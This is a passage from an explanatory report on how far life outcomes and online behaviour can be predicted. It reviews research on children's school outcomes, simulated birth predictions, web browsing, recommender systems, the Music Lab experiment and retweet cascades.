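| 80 children | 0.360 | 0.005 | 0.365 |
| 8 children, one useful question added | 0.270 | 0.068 | 0.338 |
| 8 children, one useless question added | 0.360 | 0.090 | 0.450 |
| 8 children, three useless questions added | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.720 |

Using ten times as many children removes most of the learning error but none of the irreducible error. Adding the useful question leaves only four children in each half, but here it reduces the irreducible error by more than it increases the learning error. Adding three useless questions leaves one child per group and almost doubles the total error.

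According to Lundberg and colleagues, learning error is high in such tasks because there are many features, few families and little expert knowledge about which features matter. Even if all 12,942 features had only two possible values, there would be more combinations than people who have ever lived. Real models avoid this problem by assuming simple patterns, for instance that each extra year of a mother's education makes the same difference. But a model limited to the 1,000 features an expert considered most promising, and to interactions between pairs of them, would still have 500,500 quantities to estimate from 2,121 families.

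The Dutch birth contest fits this account, since the questions about intentions mattered slightly more than millions of additional people.

Lundberg and colleagues expect most predictions of life outcomes from long-running surveys to be poor, except when an earlier value of the outcome is a good guide or the horizon is very short, such as a day. They studied only one outcome and call this speculation, but successful predictions in other studies fit these exceptions, such as those of a teenager's height or a phone's location in the next hour.

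### Why interviews cannot measure the causes

The interviews suggest reasons for the errors, but they can't show how much error each reason accounts for. The researchers deliberately included the most extreme cases, which made up 18 of the 45 families they first selected. The share of these families who had suffered a bereavement, for example, would be a poor estimate of how much bereavement matters among all families.

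An event can also transform one life but explain very little of the overall error. Suppose that one child in 100 loses a parent between nine and 15, and that this lowers their grades by half a point on average. Bereavement would account for 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.5² = 0.0025 of the variance in grades, less than 1 per cent of the 0.36 in the example above.

Nobody can say how much of the error in a single child's prediction is irreducible. The prediction for Hennessey was 1.46 points too high. If children with her answers averaged 2.7, the survey lacked something important about her, but if they averaged 1.5, the model had learned badly from information it already had. The survey asked so many questions that probably no other child in it gave the same answers, so nobody can tell from the data which is true.

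To measure how much a circumstance missing from the data matters, researchers would have to record it for a large sample and compare predictions with and without it. Sivak and colleagues did this for intentions to have children, but nobody has done it for helpful neighbours.

### Hindsight

Some children who lose a parent keep up their grades, and anyone predicting Bella's future just after her father's funeral would have had to allow for that. Her difficulties at school seem a natural result of his death to someone who knows how her story ends.

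Psychologists call this tendency hindsight bias. In 1975, Baruch Fischhoff asked people to read about past events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and to judge how likely each possible outcome had been. People he told that a particular outcome had occurred rated it as more likely than people who did not know the outcome. Fischhoff called this "creeping determinism", according to *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* (2005), a summary on the US patient-safety website AHRQ PSNet.

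FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the study and two failures. In the successful attempt, with 890 participants, knowing the outcome raised people's estimates by an average of 0.6 standard deviations. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler, 2022) also found the bias, using a new experimental design. The bias therefore seems real, though it may not appear in every setting.

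Life-history interviews may be especially prone to hindsight bias. *Complexity in simulation-based education* reports that simple, coherent explanations strengthen the bias by making an outcome seem inevitable, and an interviewer who asks for "the whole story" encourages such explanations. Keeping the lead interviewer uninformed helps only partly, because the young people knew how they had done at school. The team also interviewed some families for whom the prediction had been accurate, which gives a useful comparison, but there were few of them.

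A stricter test would ask people who had not met the families to predict the grades from the interview material, with any mention of grades removed. If they did much better than the model, the stories would contain real predictive information.

### Simulating who has a child

Births are a good subject for measuring chance because medical research has estimated how likely people are to conceive and how often pregnancies fail. Sivak and colleagues used these estimates to simulate births in an artificial population. They started from 1,231 women in the Dutch survey and copied women at random until 1,382 simulated people represented the survey and 500,000 represented the registers.

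Each simulated person has an age, may have a partner, and may intend to have a child within three years. People with a partner who want a child start trying at once and never stop. The program assigns each of them a random level of fertility, which declines with age, and a random age at which they become sterile. It then randomly determines the month they conceive and whether the pregnancy ends in a live birth. People without a partner have no children. Those with a partner who don't want a child have one only if their contraception fails, and the program randomly selects the people this happens to.

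The researchers then fitted a simple model that predicted the simulated births from age, partnership and intention alone, and tested it on simulated people not used to fit it. Since only these facts and chance determine births in the simulation, they treated the model's F1 score as the ceiling. A more flexible model scored almost the same.

The ceiling is fairly high because much of the randomness affects when people have a child rather than whether they do. Leaving aside miscarriages, a couple with a 20 per cent chance of conceiving each month has a 49 per cent chance of having a baby within a year, because they need to conceive in about the first three months. To have one within three years, they have about 27 months to conceive, and the probability rises to 99.8 per cent. For a couple with a monthly chance of 5 per cent, the three-year probability is only 75 per cent, so most of the unpredictable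 outcomes over three years concern less fertile couples.

### The effect of contraceptive failure

The ceiling depends heavily on what share of births result from contraceptive failure, which nobody knows. About 17 per cent of Dutch births are unplanned, but some of these parents used no contraception or used it incorrectly. Such behaviour varies with age, education and income, so it is partly predictable. Sivak and colleagues therefore used 1 per cent as their main assumption and 17 per cent as the upper extreme.

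| Assumption | Survey: F1 ceiling | Survey: share of new parents found | Registers: F1 ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contraceptive failures, and all current pregnancies succeed | 0.96 | 99% | 0.98 |
| No contraceptive failures, but current pregnancies can fail | 0.95 | 99% | 0.97 |
| 1% of births from contraceptive failure | 0.94 | 98% | 0.96 |
| 17% of births from contraceptive failure | 0.86 | 83% | 0.88 |

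Contraceptive failures lower the F1 score because the model misses nearly all of the resulting births. Suppose 170 of 1,000 new parents had a child because contraception failed. The model can then identify at most about 830 of the 1,000. It also wrongly predicts a child for about 82 people, mostly those who tried to conceive without success, so its score is about 0.87. If only 10 of the births came from contraceptive failure, the model would identify about 980 new parents, wrongly predict a child for 97 people, and score 0.94.

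### Comparing the ceiling with real scores

The best F1 scores in the contest were 0.76 for the survey and 0.59 for the registers. If the simulated ceilings are roughly right, chance in conception, pregnancy and contraception would explain only part of the errors, between a quarter and three-fifths of the survey model's distance from a perfect score and between a tenth and three-tenths of the register model's. These shares are rough, because F1 scores don't divide neatly into parts and depend on how common births are.

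The evidence is weaker for the survey than for the registers. If 17 per cent of births result from contraceptive failure, the survey ceiling has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.81 to 0.92. The interval for the best model's score is 0.68 to 0.83. The two overlap slightly, so under that assumption the best model may have been close to the ceiling.

Better algorithms alone could not close the whole gap, because the registers lack some of the necessary information. The simulated ceilings for the survey and the registers use the same three facts about each person and differ only in the number of simulated people. Real registers do not record intentions, so the highest score that any model could reach with them is probably lower than the simulated ceiling.

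Some of the gap must also come from chance that the simulation leaves out. In the simulation, couples never separate, nobody changes their mind or puts off trying for a child, and single people never meet a partner. People in the survey were less consistent. Those who hoped for a child within three years were much less likely to have one in that time than those who hoped for one within a year or two. Of 337 women with partners who did not expect another child, 12 had one anyway. Sivak and colleagues conclude that they probably underestimated the role of chance.

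They also acknowledge that the ceiling could instead be higher with genetic data or medical tests. The program treats differences in fertility between people of the same age as chance, but such data might reveal some of them in advance.

### What "chance" means in a life outcome

Demographers separate the effects of luck from the effects of differences between people. *Variance as a life history outcome* calls individuals homogeneous if they face the same rates of death, reproduction and other events at every stage of life, so any differences in how their lives turn out are due to luck. *Stochasticity, heterogeneity, and variance in longevity in human populations* (Hartemink, Missov and Caswell, 2017) used this distinction to divide the variation in lifespan in Sweden, France and Italy into a part due to differences in frailty and a part due to chance.

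Hidden differences can be hard to tell from luck. Suppose that 100 couples try for a child for 27 months and 75 of them conceive. Perhaps all the couples had the same 5 per cent chance each month, and 25 were unlucky. Or perhaps 25 were infertile from the start and the others were certain to conceive. A list of who conceived would look the same in both cases, but a fertility test could have predicted every outcome in the second case and none in the first.

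Chance in this sense is the variation that remains after researchers have chosen what to include in a model. Like irreducible error, it depends on the information used, as Yan and Rahal stress. Bella's father's death counts as irreducible error for a prediction made when she was nine, but a survey could record it for a prediction made when she was 14.

Some evidence suggests that better measurement would still leave a lot unexplained. Breen and Seltzer note that identical twins can die at very different ages even though they share their genes and often much of their environment. They also cite a simulation in which children inherit their parents' frailty directly, yet inherited frailty accounts for only 2 to 5 per cent of the variation in lifespan. But twins do not live identical lives, so comparing them can't show that the remaining differences have no cause.

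Freiesleben and Zezulka warn that governments may miss opportunities to help people if they wrongly conclude that lives are unpredictable, and may waste money and harm people if they expect too much of predictions.

A simulated ceiling also does not show that births are physically undetermined. Sivak and colleagues produced their results with R and Python, programming languages whose standard random-number generators follow a fixed rule from a starting number. Someone who knew the program and that number could predict every simulated birth, which would be impossible from each person's age, partnership and intentions alone.

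## Predicting what one person does online

Websites and apps record what people do in far more detail than surveys or registers, often second by second. Yet most predictions of which film or product a person will choose next are wrong. The calculated upper limits on how accurately online behaviour can be predicted are high, but no higher than those for physical movement. This suggests that poor data is not the main obstacle to predicting individuals.

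### Web browsing

In *Web Routineness and Limits of Predictability* (2020), Kulshrestha, Oliveira and colleagues applied the method of Song et al. to websites instead of phone towers. Their data cover the desktop browsing of 2,148 German internet users in October 2018. A company paid these users for permission to track them. The researchers excluded 693 people who had moved between sites fewer than 100 times, which left 1,455.

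They treated each web domain, such as facebook.com, as a place. To separate the time people spend on a site from their moves between sites, they turned the browsing records into three kinds of sequence. Suppose someone reads email (E) for three minutes, uses a search engine (S) for ten seconds, reads a newspaper (N) for two minutes and then returns to email for a minute.

| What the sequence contains | Example | What there is to predict | Average ceiling |
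|---|---|---|---|
| Main site in each minute of browsing | EEENNE | site in the next minute | 85% |
| The same, without repeats | ENE | next different site, ignoring most short visits | 59% |
| Every change of site | ESNE | next different site | 69% |

As with physical movement, the highest figure is in large part due to people staying where they are. The figures of 59 and 69 per cent differ because the average visit lasted only 37 seconds, so a minute-by-minute record misses many visits. Some of these short visits are probably routine, such as returning to a search engine between results, and including them makes browsing look more regular.

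Longer time slots lowered the ceiling, as they do for location, and so did predicting individual pages instead of domains.

They required 100 moves because at that length one more move changed a person's ceiling by only 0.6 percentage points on average. But these changes can add up over hundreds of moves, so the ceilings for people with short records are uncertain.

### Differences between people

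Song et al. found no significant differences in predictability by age or sex, but Kulshrestha and colleagues did. If we pick a woman and a man at random from their data, the woman has the higher ceiling on predictability about 56 per cent of the time. The paper describes this as an 11 per cent chance that the woman is more predictable, but 11 per cent is the difference between the woman's chance of having the higher ceiling and the man's. People aged 35 to 44 were the hardest to predict. Someone under 25 had a higher ceiling than someone in that group about two-thirds of the time.

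People's predictability was more closely related to their browsing habits than to their age or sex. The ceiling for the next minute correlated at 0.65 with the average length of a person's visits, which therefore accounts for about 42 per cent of the variation between people. The number of different sites they visited accounts for only about 5 per cent. Women stayed slightly longer on each site than men and visited fewer sites, which may explain why they were more predictable. But Kulshrestha and colleagues report that the differences by age and sex also appear in predictions of the next site, so they do not come only from people staying on the same site.

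### Browsing compared with physical movement

Kulshrestha and colleagues conclude that people are less predictable online than in physical space. They compare their figure of 85 per cent with Song et al.'s 93 per cent, and their figure of 59 per cent with the 71 per cent that Ikanovic and Mollgaard calculated for the next place Danish students would go.

Two differences bias the first comparison in opposite directions. Phone records include the nights, when almost everyone is at home and easy to predict, whereas the browsing records leave out every minute without browsing. But browsing is predicted one minute ahead and location an hour ahead, which should make browsing easier to predict. Kulshrestha and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which time steps would be comparable.

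The second comparison partly avoids fixed time steps, but its result depends on whether short visits count. If they do, the ceiling for the next website is 69 per cent, close to the students' 71 per cent. The next website therefore seems about as predictable as the next place, or somewhat less.

Repetition can also inflate estimates of how predictable other online behaviour could be. In their review, Xu, Bi and colleagues describe research on predicting whom people contact next by text message, email or phone. Text messages were the most predictable, mainly because people often send several in a row to the same person. When the researchers removed these bursts, predictability dropped sharply.

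### An online game

In *Entropy and the Predictability of Online Life*, Sinatra and Szell (2013) studied Pardus, an online game in which thousands of players travel, trade, make friends and fight. The game's records are much more complete than phone data. The researchers recorded which of 400 sectors each of 1,458 players was in at the same time every day for 1,000 days. The highest possible accuracy in predicting a player's sector was most often about 50 per cent using only how often the player visited each sector, and about 90 per cent when the player's location the day before was also known. Days without movement were included, so staying put probably explains part of this difference.

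Sinatra and Szell also analysed what the 1,758 most active players did to one another. They distinguished eight actions, such as sending a message, trading, attacking and marking someone as an enemy, and counted performing and receiving each one as separate events. The frequencies of these 16 events alone would allow the next one to be predicted correctly at most about 73 per cent of the time. Knowing the previous event as well raised that limit to about 80 per cent. The order of events therefore mattered much less for actions than for movement.

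These ceilings may be far above what anyone could achieve. The frequency-based entropy of a typical player's events was about 2 bits, which Fano's inequality converts into a ceiling of about 71 per cent when there are 16 options. But the entropy would also be about 2 bits if four kinds of event were equally common and the other 12 hardly ever happened. A guesser who knew only the frequencies would then be right about 25 per cent of the time. The best accuracy such a guesser can achieve is the share of the player's most common event, so there is no need for Fano's inequality.

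Sinatra and Szell conclude that what happens next is easiest to predict after hostile acts such as attacks and hardest after friendly ones such as trade. This conclusion is doubtful because their printed formula weights each kind of act by how often it occurs, which gives rare acts a low entropy whether or not they help predict what follows.

### Apps and shops

People use their phones in a fairly regular way. In *Apps, Places and People*, De Nadai, Cardoso and colleagues (2019) followed the app use and movements of 415,000 people in a European country for six months. People used 27 apps on average, but their two favourites made up more than 40 per cent of their use. For 97.5 per cent of people, the number of apps they used regularly stayed about constant, even as the apps themselves changed. The number of familiar places that people keep is similarly stable, at about 25.

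New apps hinder prediction less than new places do. In the curves De Nadai and colleagues fitted, following someone for four times as long reveals 1.8 times as many apps but 2.4 times as many places. They did not calculate a predictability ceiling, but *On the Feature Discovery for App Usage Prediction in Smartphones* (2013) reports how well actual models predicted the next app. Among people whose app use had an entropy of 3 (equivalent to eight equally likely apps, if the unit is bits), the best method was right about half the time and the others less than 40 per cent of the time.

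Shopping is harder to predict. *The predictability of consumer visitation patterns* (Krumme, Llorente and colleagues, 2013) used card payments by tens of thousands of customers of two financial institutions, one North American and one European, to predict which shop each person would go to next. The best model was right only 25 to 27 per cent of the time. It learned from all customers how people move between shops, and did slightly better than models that learned only from the person's own purchases.

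One reason is that shoppers spread their visits widely. Their favourite shop accounted for only 13 per cent of visits in North America and 22 per cent in Europe, whereas many people spend more than half their time at home. Knowing the order of visits also helped prediction much less than in phone records. When Krumme and colleagues put each week's shops in a fixed order, the entropy fell considerably. People therefore seem to return to the same shops but vary the order, going to the supermarket before the post office one week and after it the next.

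### Predicting someone's words from their contacts

A platform also has data on the people someone talks to. Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2017), in *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, measured how much these contacts reveal about the next word a person will write. They collected about 31 million public tweets, excluding retweets, from 927 Twitter users and the 15 accounts each user mentioned most often.

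The researchers used the same estimator as Song et al., with words in place of phone towers, but looked for repeats in a contact's earlier text instead of the person's own. Suppose someone tweets "train is late again" after a contact has written "my train is late". Starting from "train", the longest stretch the contact has already used is three words, "train is late", so the shortest new stretch, Λ, is four words. Longer matches mean the contact's text leaves less uncertainty about the person's words. For a person with several contacts, the researchers used the longest match from any of them.

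A person's own earlier tweets left about 6.6 bits of uncertainty about their next word, equivalent to choosing among 97 equally likely words from a typical vocabulary of 5,000. The tweets of eight or nine contacts together were as informative as the person's own, and those of ten were more informative. The researchers fitted a curve to the results for up to 15 contacts to estimate the limit for a very large number of contacts.

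| Text available | Ceiling for the next word |
|---|---|
| The person's own earlier tweets | 53% |
| Tweets by many strangers | 51% |
| Tweets by many contacts | 61% |
| Tweets by many contacts and the person | 64% |

Contacts were more informative if they often mentioned the person, and less so if they had many contacts or tweeted very often. This doesn't prove that contacts influence what people write. Friends may use the same words because they have similar interests or are reacting to the same news.

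The figures are more useful for comparing sources of text than for estimating how accurately the next word can be predicted. If the next word were one of 97 equally likely words, the best guess would be right 1 per cent of the time. The 53 per cent ceiling assumes the opposite extreme, in which one word is very likely and thousands of others share the remaining probability equally.

The figures for contacts are not strict upper limits either, because the method detects only repeated words. If someone always tweeted a French translation of a friend's last English tweet, the method would find almost no matches, although anyone with a dictionary could predict the tweets.

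### What remains when someone leaves

Bagrow and colleagues conclude that a platform may keep about 95 per cent of its potential accuracy in predicting people who delete their accounts, because their contacts' tweets give a ceiling of 61 per cent, compared with 64 per cent when their own tweets are included. But much of this accuracy comes from common English phrases and the news of the day, so even strangers' tweets give a ceiling of 51 per cent. Contacts' tweets raise that ceiling by 10 percentage points, and contacts' tweets together with the person's own raise it by 13. By this measure, contacts still provide about three-quarters of what the platform could learn.

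The study did not follow anyone who left Twitter. All 927 people were still tweeting during the period it covered, and their contacts' tweets could include replies to them. As Bagrow and colleagues acknowledge, those conversations end after someone leaves, and the information gradually goes out of date. Recent text matters, since ignoring the last four hours of a person's own tweets reduced predictability by 1.4 per cent, compared with the 1.9 per cent that the closest contact's tweets added.

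The platform also has to know who the person's contacts are. The researchers identified them from the person's own tweets, which a platform may have for a former user. For someone who never joined, it would need another source, such as address books that its users have uploaded. The study predicted words, so it does not show how accurately a platform could infer a former user's political views or purchases.

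### When a person's own history is available

In *Predicting Individual Behavior with Social Networks*, Goel and Goldstein (2013) tested whether a person's contacts help to predict what that person does. They built a network of 132 million Yahoo users, linking people who had exchanged emails or instant messages. They ranked people by how likely they were to click on an advert, join an online fantasy football league or buy something from a department store chain. The table shows how many of the 100,000 highest-ranked people joined the league or bought something.

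| Information used for the ranking | Joined the league | Bought from the store |
|---|---|---|
| None (average for everyone) | 6% | 52% |
| Age and sex | 19% | 56% |
| Age, sex and contacts' past behaviour | 49% | 63% |

Contacts were therefore very useful when the only other information was age and sex, but much less useful once the model included the person's own past behaviour. For the league, when the model included whether someone had played the year before, the share who joined rose to 82 per cent, and adding contacts raised it only to 87 per cent. For the store, contacts added almost nothing once the model included how much the person had spent there in the previous six months. That amount was very informative. Of the people who had spent about $200, 62 per cent bought something in the next six months, compared with 86 per cent of those who had spent $1,000.

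The adverts also show that a strong clue is of little use for predicting a population if hardly anyone has it. People with a contact who had clicked on one film's advert were 12 times as likely as other people to click on it. But only one person in 2,700 had such a contact, and even among those people more than 99 per cent did not click.

On Twitter, data about a person's contacts improved predictions even when the person's own text was available. But both studies suggest that such data is most useful when data about the person is missing. Goel and Goldstein give the example of new members, who may import their address books before doing anything else on a site.

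### Recommender systems

A sequential recommender system uses the films, songs or products that a person has chosen so far to predict the next one. Catalogues can contain millions of items, which makes ceilings on accuracy based on Fano's inequality almost meaningless. If the uncertainty about a person's next purchase is 5 bits, the ceiling is 39 per cent with 100 products in the catalogue and 79 per cent with a million, although the person is no easier to predict.

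Xu, Ding and Li (2026), in *On the Accuracy Limits of Sequential Recommender Systems*, propose a measure that does not depend on the size of the catalogue. Let p be the probability of the most likely next item. The entropy S is the average of −log₂ of the items' probabilities, and no item has a probability above p, so S is at least −log₂ p. Rearranging gives

p ≥ 2^(−S).

With 5 bits of entropy, the best possible guesser is right at least 3 per cent of the time, the same as when guessing among 32 equally likely items. The best attainable accuracy may be much higher, so a model that is right about 3 per cent of the time may still have a lot of room for improvement.

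Xu, Ding and Li trained 18 recommendation models on 11 public datasets to see how well real systems do. The table gives the score of the best model on six of the datasets.

| Dataset | Next item | Items to choose from | First guess right | Right item among 20 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | learning exercise | 208,232 | 45% | 68% |
| LastFM | music | 12,523 | 9% | 25% |
| MovieLens-1M | film | 3,706 | 7% | 39% |
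| Online Retail | product | 2,979 | 3% | 33% |
| TaFeng | grocery item | 23,812 | 1% | 13% |
| Delicious | bookmarked page | 10,345 | 0% | 2% |

Exercises are much easier to predict than the other items, probably because the course largely determines their order. For films, music and shopping, the models' first guess was wrong more than 90 per cent of the time. These models are standard academic designs trained on public data, so the largest commercial systems, which have far more data on each person, may do better.

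The new measure ranked the 11 datasets by difficulty in nearly the same order as the best models' scores did, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The Fano ceiling did almost as well, at 0.86. But Xu, Ding and Li compared both with how often the right item was among 20 guesses, whereas the formulas concern a single guess. The result shows that entropy can be used to identify which datasets are harder, but not how accurate a recommender could become.

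Their tests on artificial data are a better check on the values themselves, because the researchers knew the highest possible accuracy. In one test, they kept that accuracy at the same low level while enlarging the catalogue. The Fano ceiling rose far above the true value, while the new measure stayed roughly constant and slightly below it, as a lower limit should.

### Whether more data help

More data on the same behaviour did not always improve accuracy. Krumme and colleagues trained models on one to six months of each shopper's purchases and found that additional months made no significant difference. They suggest that people slowly change where they shop, which makes older purchases less useful.

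Three of the datasets that Xu, Ding and Li used come from MovieLens, a film-rating service, and differ mainly in size. The best model included the right film among its 20 guesses 25 per cent of the time with 100,000 ratings, 39 per cent with a million and 29 per cent with 17.5 million. The number of films also grew, from 1,682 to 3,706 and then to 25,732, so 20 guesses covered a much smaller share of the catalogue. The drop with the largest dataset therefore doesn't show that too much data makes predictions worse.

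Another of their experiments is a better test because the people and items in the test stayed the same. The researchers added equal amounts of data from other users to the training set, but chose those users in different ways. Data from highly predictable users improved the recommendations more than data from randomly chosen users, and data from unpredictable users helped least. The difference was largest when they added only a little data. The value of more data therefore depends on whose data they are, and a model may learn little from people who behave almost at random.

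Data can also suddenly become less useful for prediction. Xu, Bi and colleagues describe a study in which predictions of bank customers' transactions became less accurate during the COVID-19 pandemic. Accuracy soon recovered for the most predictable customers but remained unstable for the least predictable.

### Whether recommendations make people more predictable

Recommendations could make behaviour more regular. If a video service shows someone 20 videos out of millions, the person will probably choose one of them, and the company knows which ones it showed. The learning exercises are an extreme case if the course largely decides which exercise the student does next.

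But recommendations can also lead people to things they would not have found alone, which would make their choices more varied. Xu, Ding and Li found that people who preferred popular items were easier to predict than those who preferred obscure ones, by both their entropy measure and the models' actual scores. So the effect of recommendations on predictability may depend on whether they steer people towards popular items or away from them.

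None of these studies can show whether recommendations make people more predictable, because they did not compare people who received recommendations with similar people who did not. A researcher could randomly assign some users of a service to personal recommendations and others to an alphabetical list, then compare how predictable their choices become. The model used to predict those choices would need to work without data on which items each person saw. Otherwise, the recommendations could appear to make people more regular when they had only given the company more information about the available choices.

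## Predicting what becomes popular online: experiments and cascades

The popularity of a song or a post is the total of many people's choices. Totals are usually easier to predict than individual choices if people choose independently, but people online can often see what others have chosen. A small early lead can then grow into a large one, which makes success hard to predict in advance but much easier once something has begun to spread.

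### The Music Lab experiment

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested how much people's influence on one another affects a song's success. They built a website, Music Lab, where visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them for free. The 14,341 participants were mostly young Americans who came from a website for teenagers.

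The researchers ran two experiments with about 7,000 people each. In each, the site randomly assigned about 1,400 people to an independent group, who saw only the band and song names. It divided the rest among eight "worlds" of about 700 each. People in these worlds also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads.

Outside an experiment, a book or song has only one history, so nobody can test whether it succeeded because of its appeal or because of luck. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, give the example of the first Harry Potter book, which eight publishers rejected. Music Lab in effect released the same songs eight times, to similar groups of people. If appeal alone determined success, each song would do about equally well each time.

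The researchers measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's share of downloads between two worlds. If a song had 2, 5 and 8 per cent of the downloads in three worlds, the differences would be 3, 3 and 6 percentage points, an average of 4. Some difference would arise even without social influence, because each world had only about 20 downloads per song, and independent choices alone would make that number vary by 4 or 5. To allow for this, they randomly split the independent group into two halves of about 700 people, compared the halves in the same way, and repeated this 1,000 times. In both experiments, the songs' shares differed significantly more between the worlds than between the halves.

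The researchers measured inequality in downloads with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all songs have the same share of downloads and close to 1 if one song has nearly all of them. The experiments differed in how prominently the site displayed popularity. The figures come from Salganik and Watts.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Order of songs in the eight worlds | random | most downloaded first |
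| Chance that a participant in these worlds played the most popular song | about 20% | almost 50% |
| Gini coefficient, independent group | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Gini coefficient, eight worlds | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |

Success was also about 50 per cent more unpredictable in the second experiment than in the first, although the difference was not quite statistically significant. Part of the difference may have come from the layout rather than from people's interest in what others liked, because a song at the top of a list is easier to find.

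Sociologists call the process behind these results cumulative advantage. A song that happens to get a few early downloads attracts more listeners, some of whom download it, which attracts still more. This early luck differs between worlds, so different songs become popular.

A song's appeal still mattered. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity in the independent group, and found that the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. In a New York Times article, *Is Justin Timberlake a Product of Cumulative Advantage?* (2007), Watts gave the example of "Lockdown", which ranked 26th of 48 songs in the independent group, but first in one world and 40th in another.

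### How much it helps to know a song's appeal

Salganik and Watts calculated how well someone who knew the songs' appeal could have predicted their success. They measured the error by adding up the differences between each song's predicted and actual share of downloads. In the second experiment, predicting an equal share for every song gave a total error of 0.77. Predicting that each song would have the same share as in the independent group reduced the error by 16 per cent, to 0.65.

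That probably understates the value of knowing a song's appeal. Social influence makes popular songs more popular and unpopular ones less so, and a forecaster who knew this could have adjusted the shares for it. The independent group's downloads were also a somewhat noisy measure of appeal, because there were only about 46 per song.

In a third experiment, with 2,930 mostly older and more international participants, the same method reduced the error by 38 per cent. Songs' success also seemed more predictable. Salganik and Watts suspect that this was because participants in the social worlds played about seven songs each, twice as many as before, so good songs were less likely to go unnoticed.

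Success in one market barely helped to predict success in another. Using the results of a world in the third experiment to predict those of a world in the second reduced the error by only 2 per cent, and predicting in the opposite direction increased it by 3 per cent. The two groups had different tastes, and chance also affected the results in each world. A television executive who buys a show because it was a hit abroad has a similar problem, although a real hit has been tested on a much larger audience than 700 listeners.

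False information about popularity can also affect success. *Leading the Herd Astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008) describes an experiment with 12,207 people in which the researchers reversed the songs' popularity rankings and showed the false figures to new participants. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs eventually recovered.

Salganik and colleagues conclude that knowing more about the songs or the participants could not remove this unpredictability. The experiment supports that well for the songs, which were identical in every world. The conclusion is less certain for the participants, because random assignment made the groups similar only on average. Each group contained different people, who arrived in a different order. Someone who knew every visitor's tastes and time of arrival might have predicted the winners, but no record company could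 know that before releasing a song.

### Skill and luck

Martin and colleagues use a simple model to separate the effects of quality and chance. They write success as

S = f(q) + ε,

where q is "skill", f(q) is the average success of items with that level of skill, and ε is luck. Skill has a broad meaning here. It covers any quality of a post or its author that affects success and is not itself luck, including how well the post suits its moment.

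Let F be the share of the variance in success that is left among items of equal skill:

F = E[Var(S | q)] / Var(S).

The numerator is the error that remains even when a forecaster knows q exactly, so the highest possible R² is 1 − F.

Suppose that half of all posts are good and get six shares on average, and the other half are poor and get two. The difference in quality contributes a variance of 4. If posts of equal quality typically differ from their average by four shares, luck contributes 16, so F is 16/20 and the best possible R² is 0.2. If they typically differ by only one share, luck contributes 1, and the best possible R² is 0.8. The difference in quality is the same in both cases, but luck accounts for most of the variance in the first.

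### Predicting retweets in advance

Nobody can observe skill directly, so Martin and colleagues tried to approximate it with as much information as possible. They collected 852 million tweets that 51 million users posted in February 2015, containing links to 100 popular English-language websites. They trained models on the first three weeks and predicted how many retweets each tweet in the last week would get, using only what was known when the user posted it. Fewer than 3 per cent of the tweets reached ten retweets.

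| Information used | R² |
|---|---|
| Content, including its topic and the past success of the same link | below 0.05 |
| Basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers | about 0.2 |
| The same facts and the user's past success | 0.42 |

The user's past success is the average number of retweets of their last 200 tweets. This average alone predicted almost as well as all the information together. On the 183 million tweets for which every feature was available, the R² rose to 0.48. Adding the topic of the tweet, or how well it matched the user's usual topics, made hardly any difference.

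Martin and colleagues suggest that much of the remaining variation is due to chance, because a single feature predicted so well and adding more helped so little. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive. Their content features were crude, recording a tweet's topic, for instance, but not whether it was funny or broke important news. Adding features that resemble the old ones will improve predictions little, even if something important is missing.

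R² also depends heavily on a few very large cascades. If a model predicts 100 retweets for a tweet that gets 10,000, the squared error is about as large as the total for 980,000 tweets whose predictions are each wrong by ten. The 0.48 is therefore a poor measure of how well the model predicted ordinary tweets.

### Simulating cascades

In a simulation, researchers can know all the starting conditions, so missing information cannot explain prediction errors. Martin and colleagues created an artificial network of 7 million users, a few of whom had very large followings. In the simulation, one user posts something, and everyone who shares it has a fixed chance of passing it on to each of their contacts. The infectiousness of a post, R₀, is the average number of other people each sharer prompts to share it.

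The researchers ran 1,000 cascades for each combination of 10,000 starting users and 800 levels of infectiousness, 8 billion in all. The 1,000 cascades in each set had identical starting conditions, so any differences in their size came from chance during the spread.

When R₀ was between 0.2 and 0.3, the average cascade was about as large as on Twitter. If every post was equally infectious, the maximum R² was 0.93, and all of that predictability came from knowing who had posted. But when infectiousness averaged 0.2 and typically varied by 15 per cent between posts, the maximum fell to 0.60, even for a forecaster who knew how infectious every post was.

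Differences in quality make success harder to predict when the forecaster knows them exactly. Martin and colleagues suggest that this is because the most infectious posts produce larger cascades, which also vary more in size. The same effect appears in a simpler network, where everyone has a similar number of contacts. If each sharer leads an average of R₀ others to share, and that number follows a Poisson distribution, the average cascade has 1 / (1 − R₀) people and a variance of R₀ / (1 − R₀)³. Raising R₀ from 0.2 to 0.8 increases the average size from 1.25 to 5, but increases the standard deviation from 0.6 to 10. A few highly infectious posts can therefore add a lot of unpredictable variation.

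The researchers then gave the forecaster only a noisy estimate of infectiousness. With R₀ at 0.3, the R² fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 as the typical error in the estimate rose from 20 to 30 per cent. These figures apply only to a forecaster who relies on the estimates. All the posts in this test were equally infectious, and a forecaster who knew that could ignore the estimates without losing accuracy. Errors in the estimates still limit prediction when posts differ, because nobody can measure how infectious a joke is before people have seen it, and a modest error in infectiousness leads to a much larger error in the predicted size.

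Martin and colleagues conclude that realistic limits are probably close to the R² of 0.48 they achieved on Twitter. This conclusion depends on how much real posts differ in infectiousness, which they did not measure. Their simulated network also lacks features of real networks, such as groups of friends who all know one another. The simulation therefore makes it plausible that the limit is well below 1, but does not show where it is.

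### Accurate averages and unpredictable cascades

A model can predict the average size of cascades very well but the size of individual cascades much less well. Martin and colleagues cite an earlier Twitter study by Eytan Bakshy and others, whose model had an R² of 0.34 for individual cascades. The R² between average predicted sizes and average actual sizes was 0.98.

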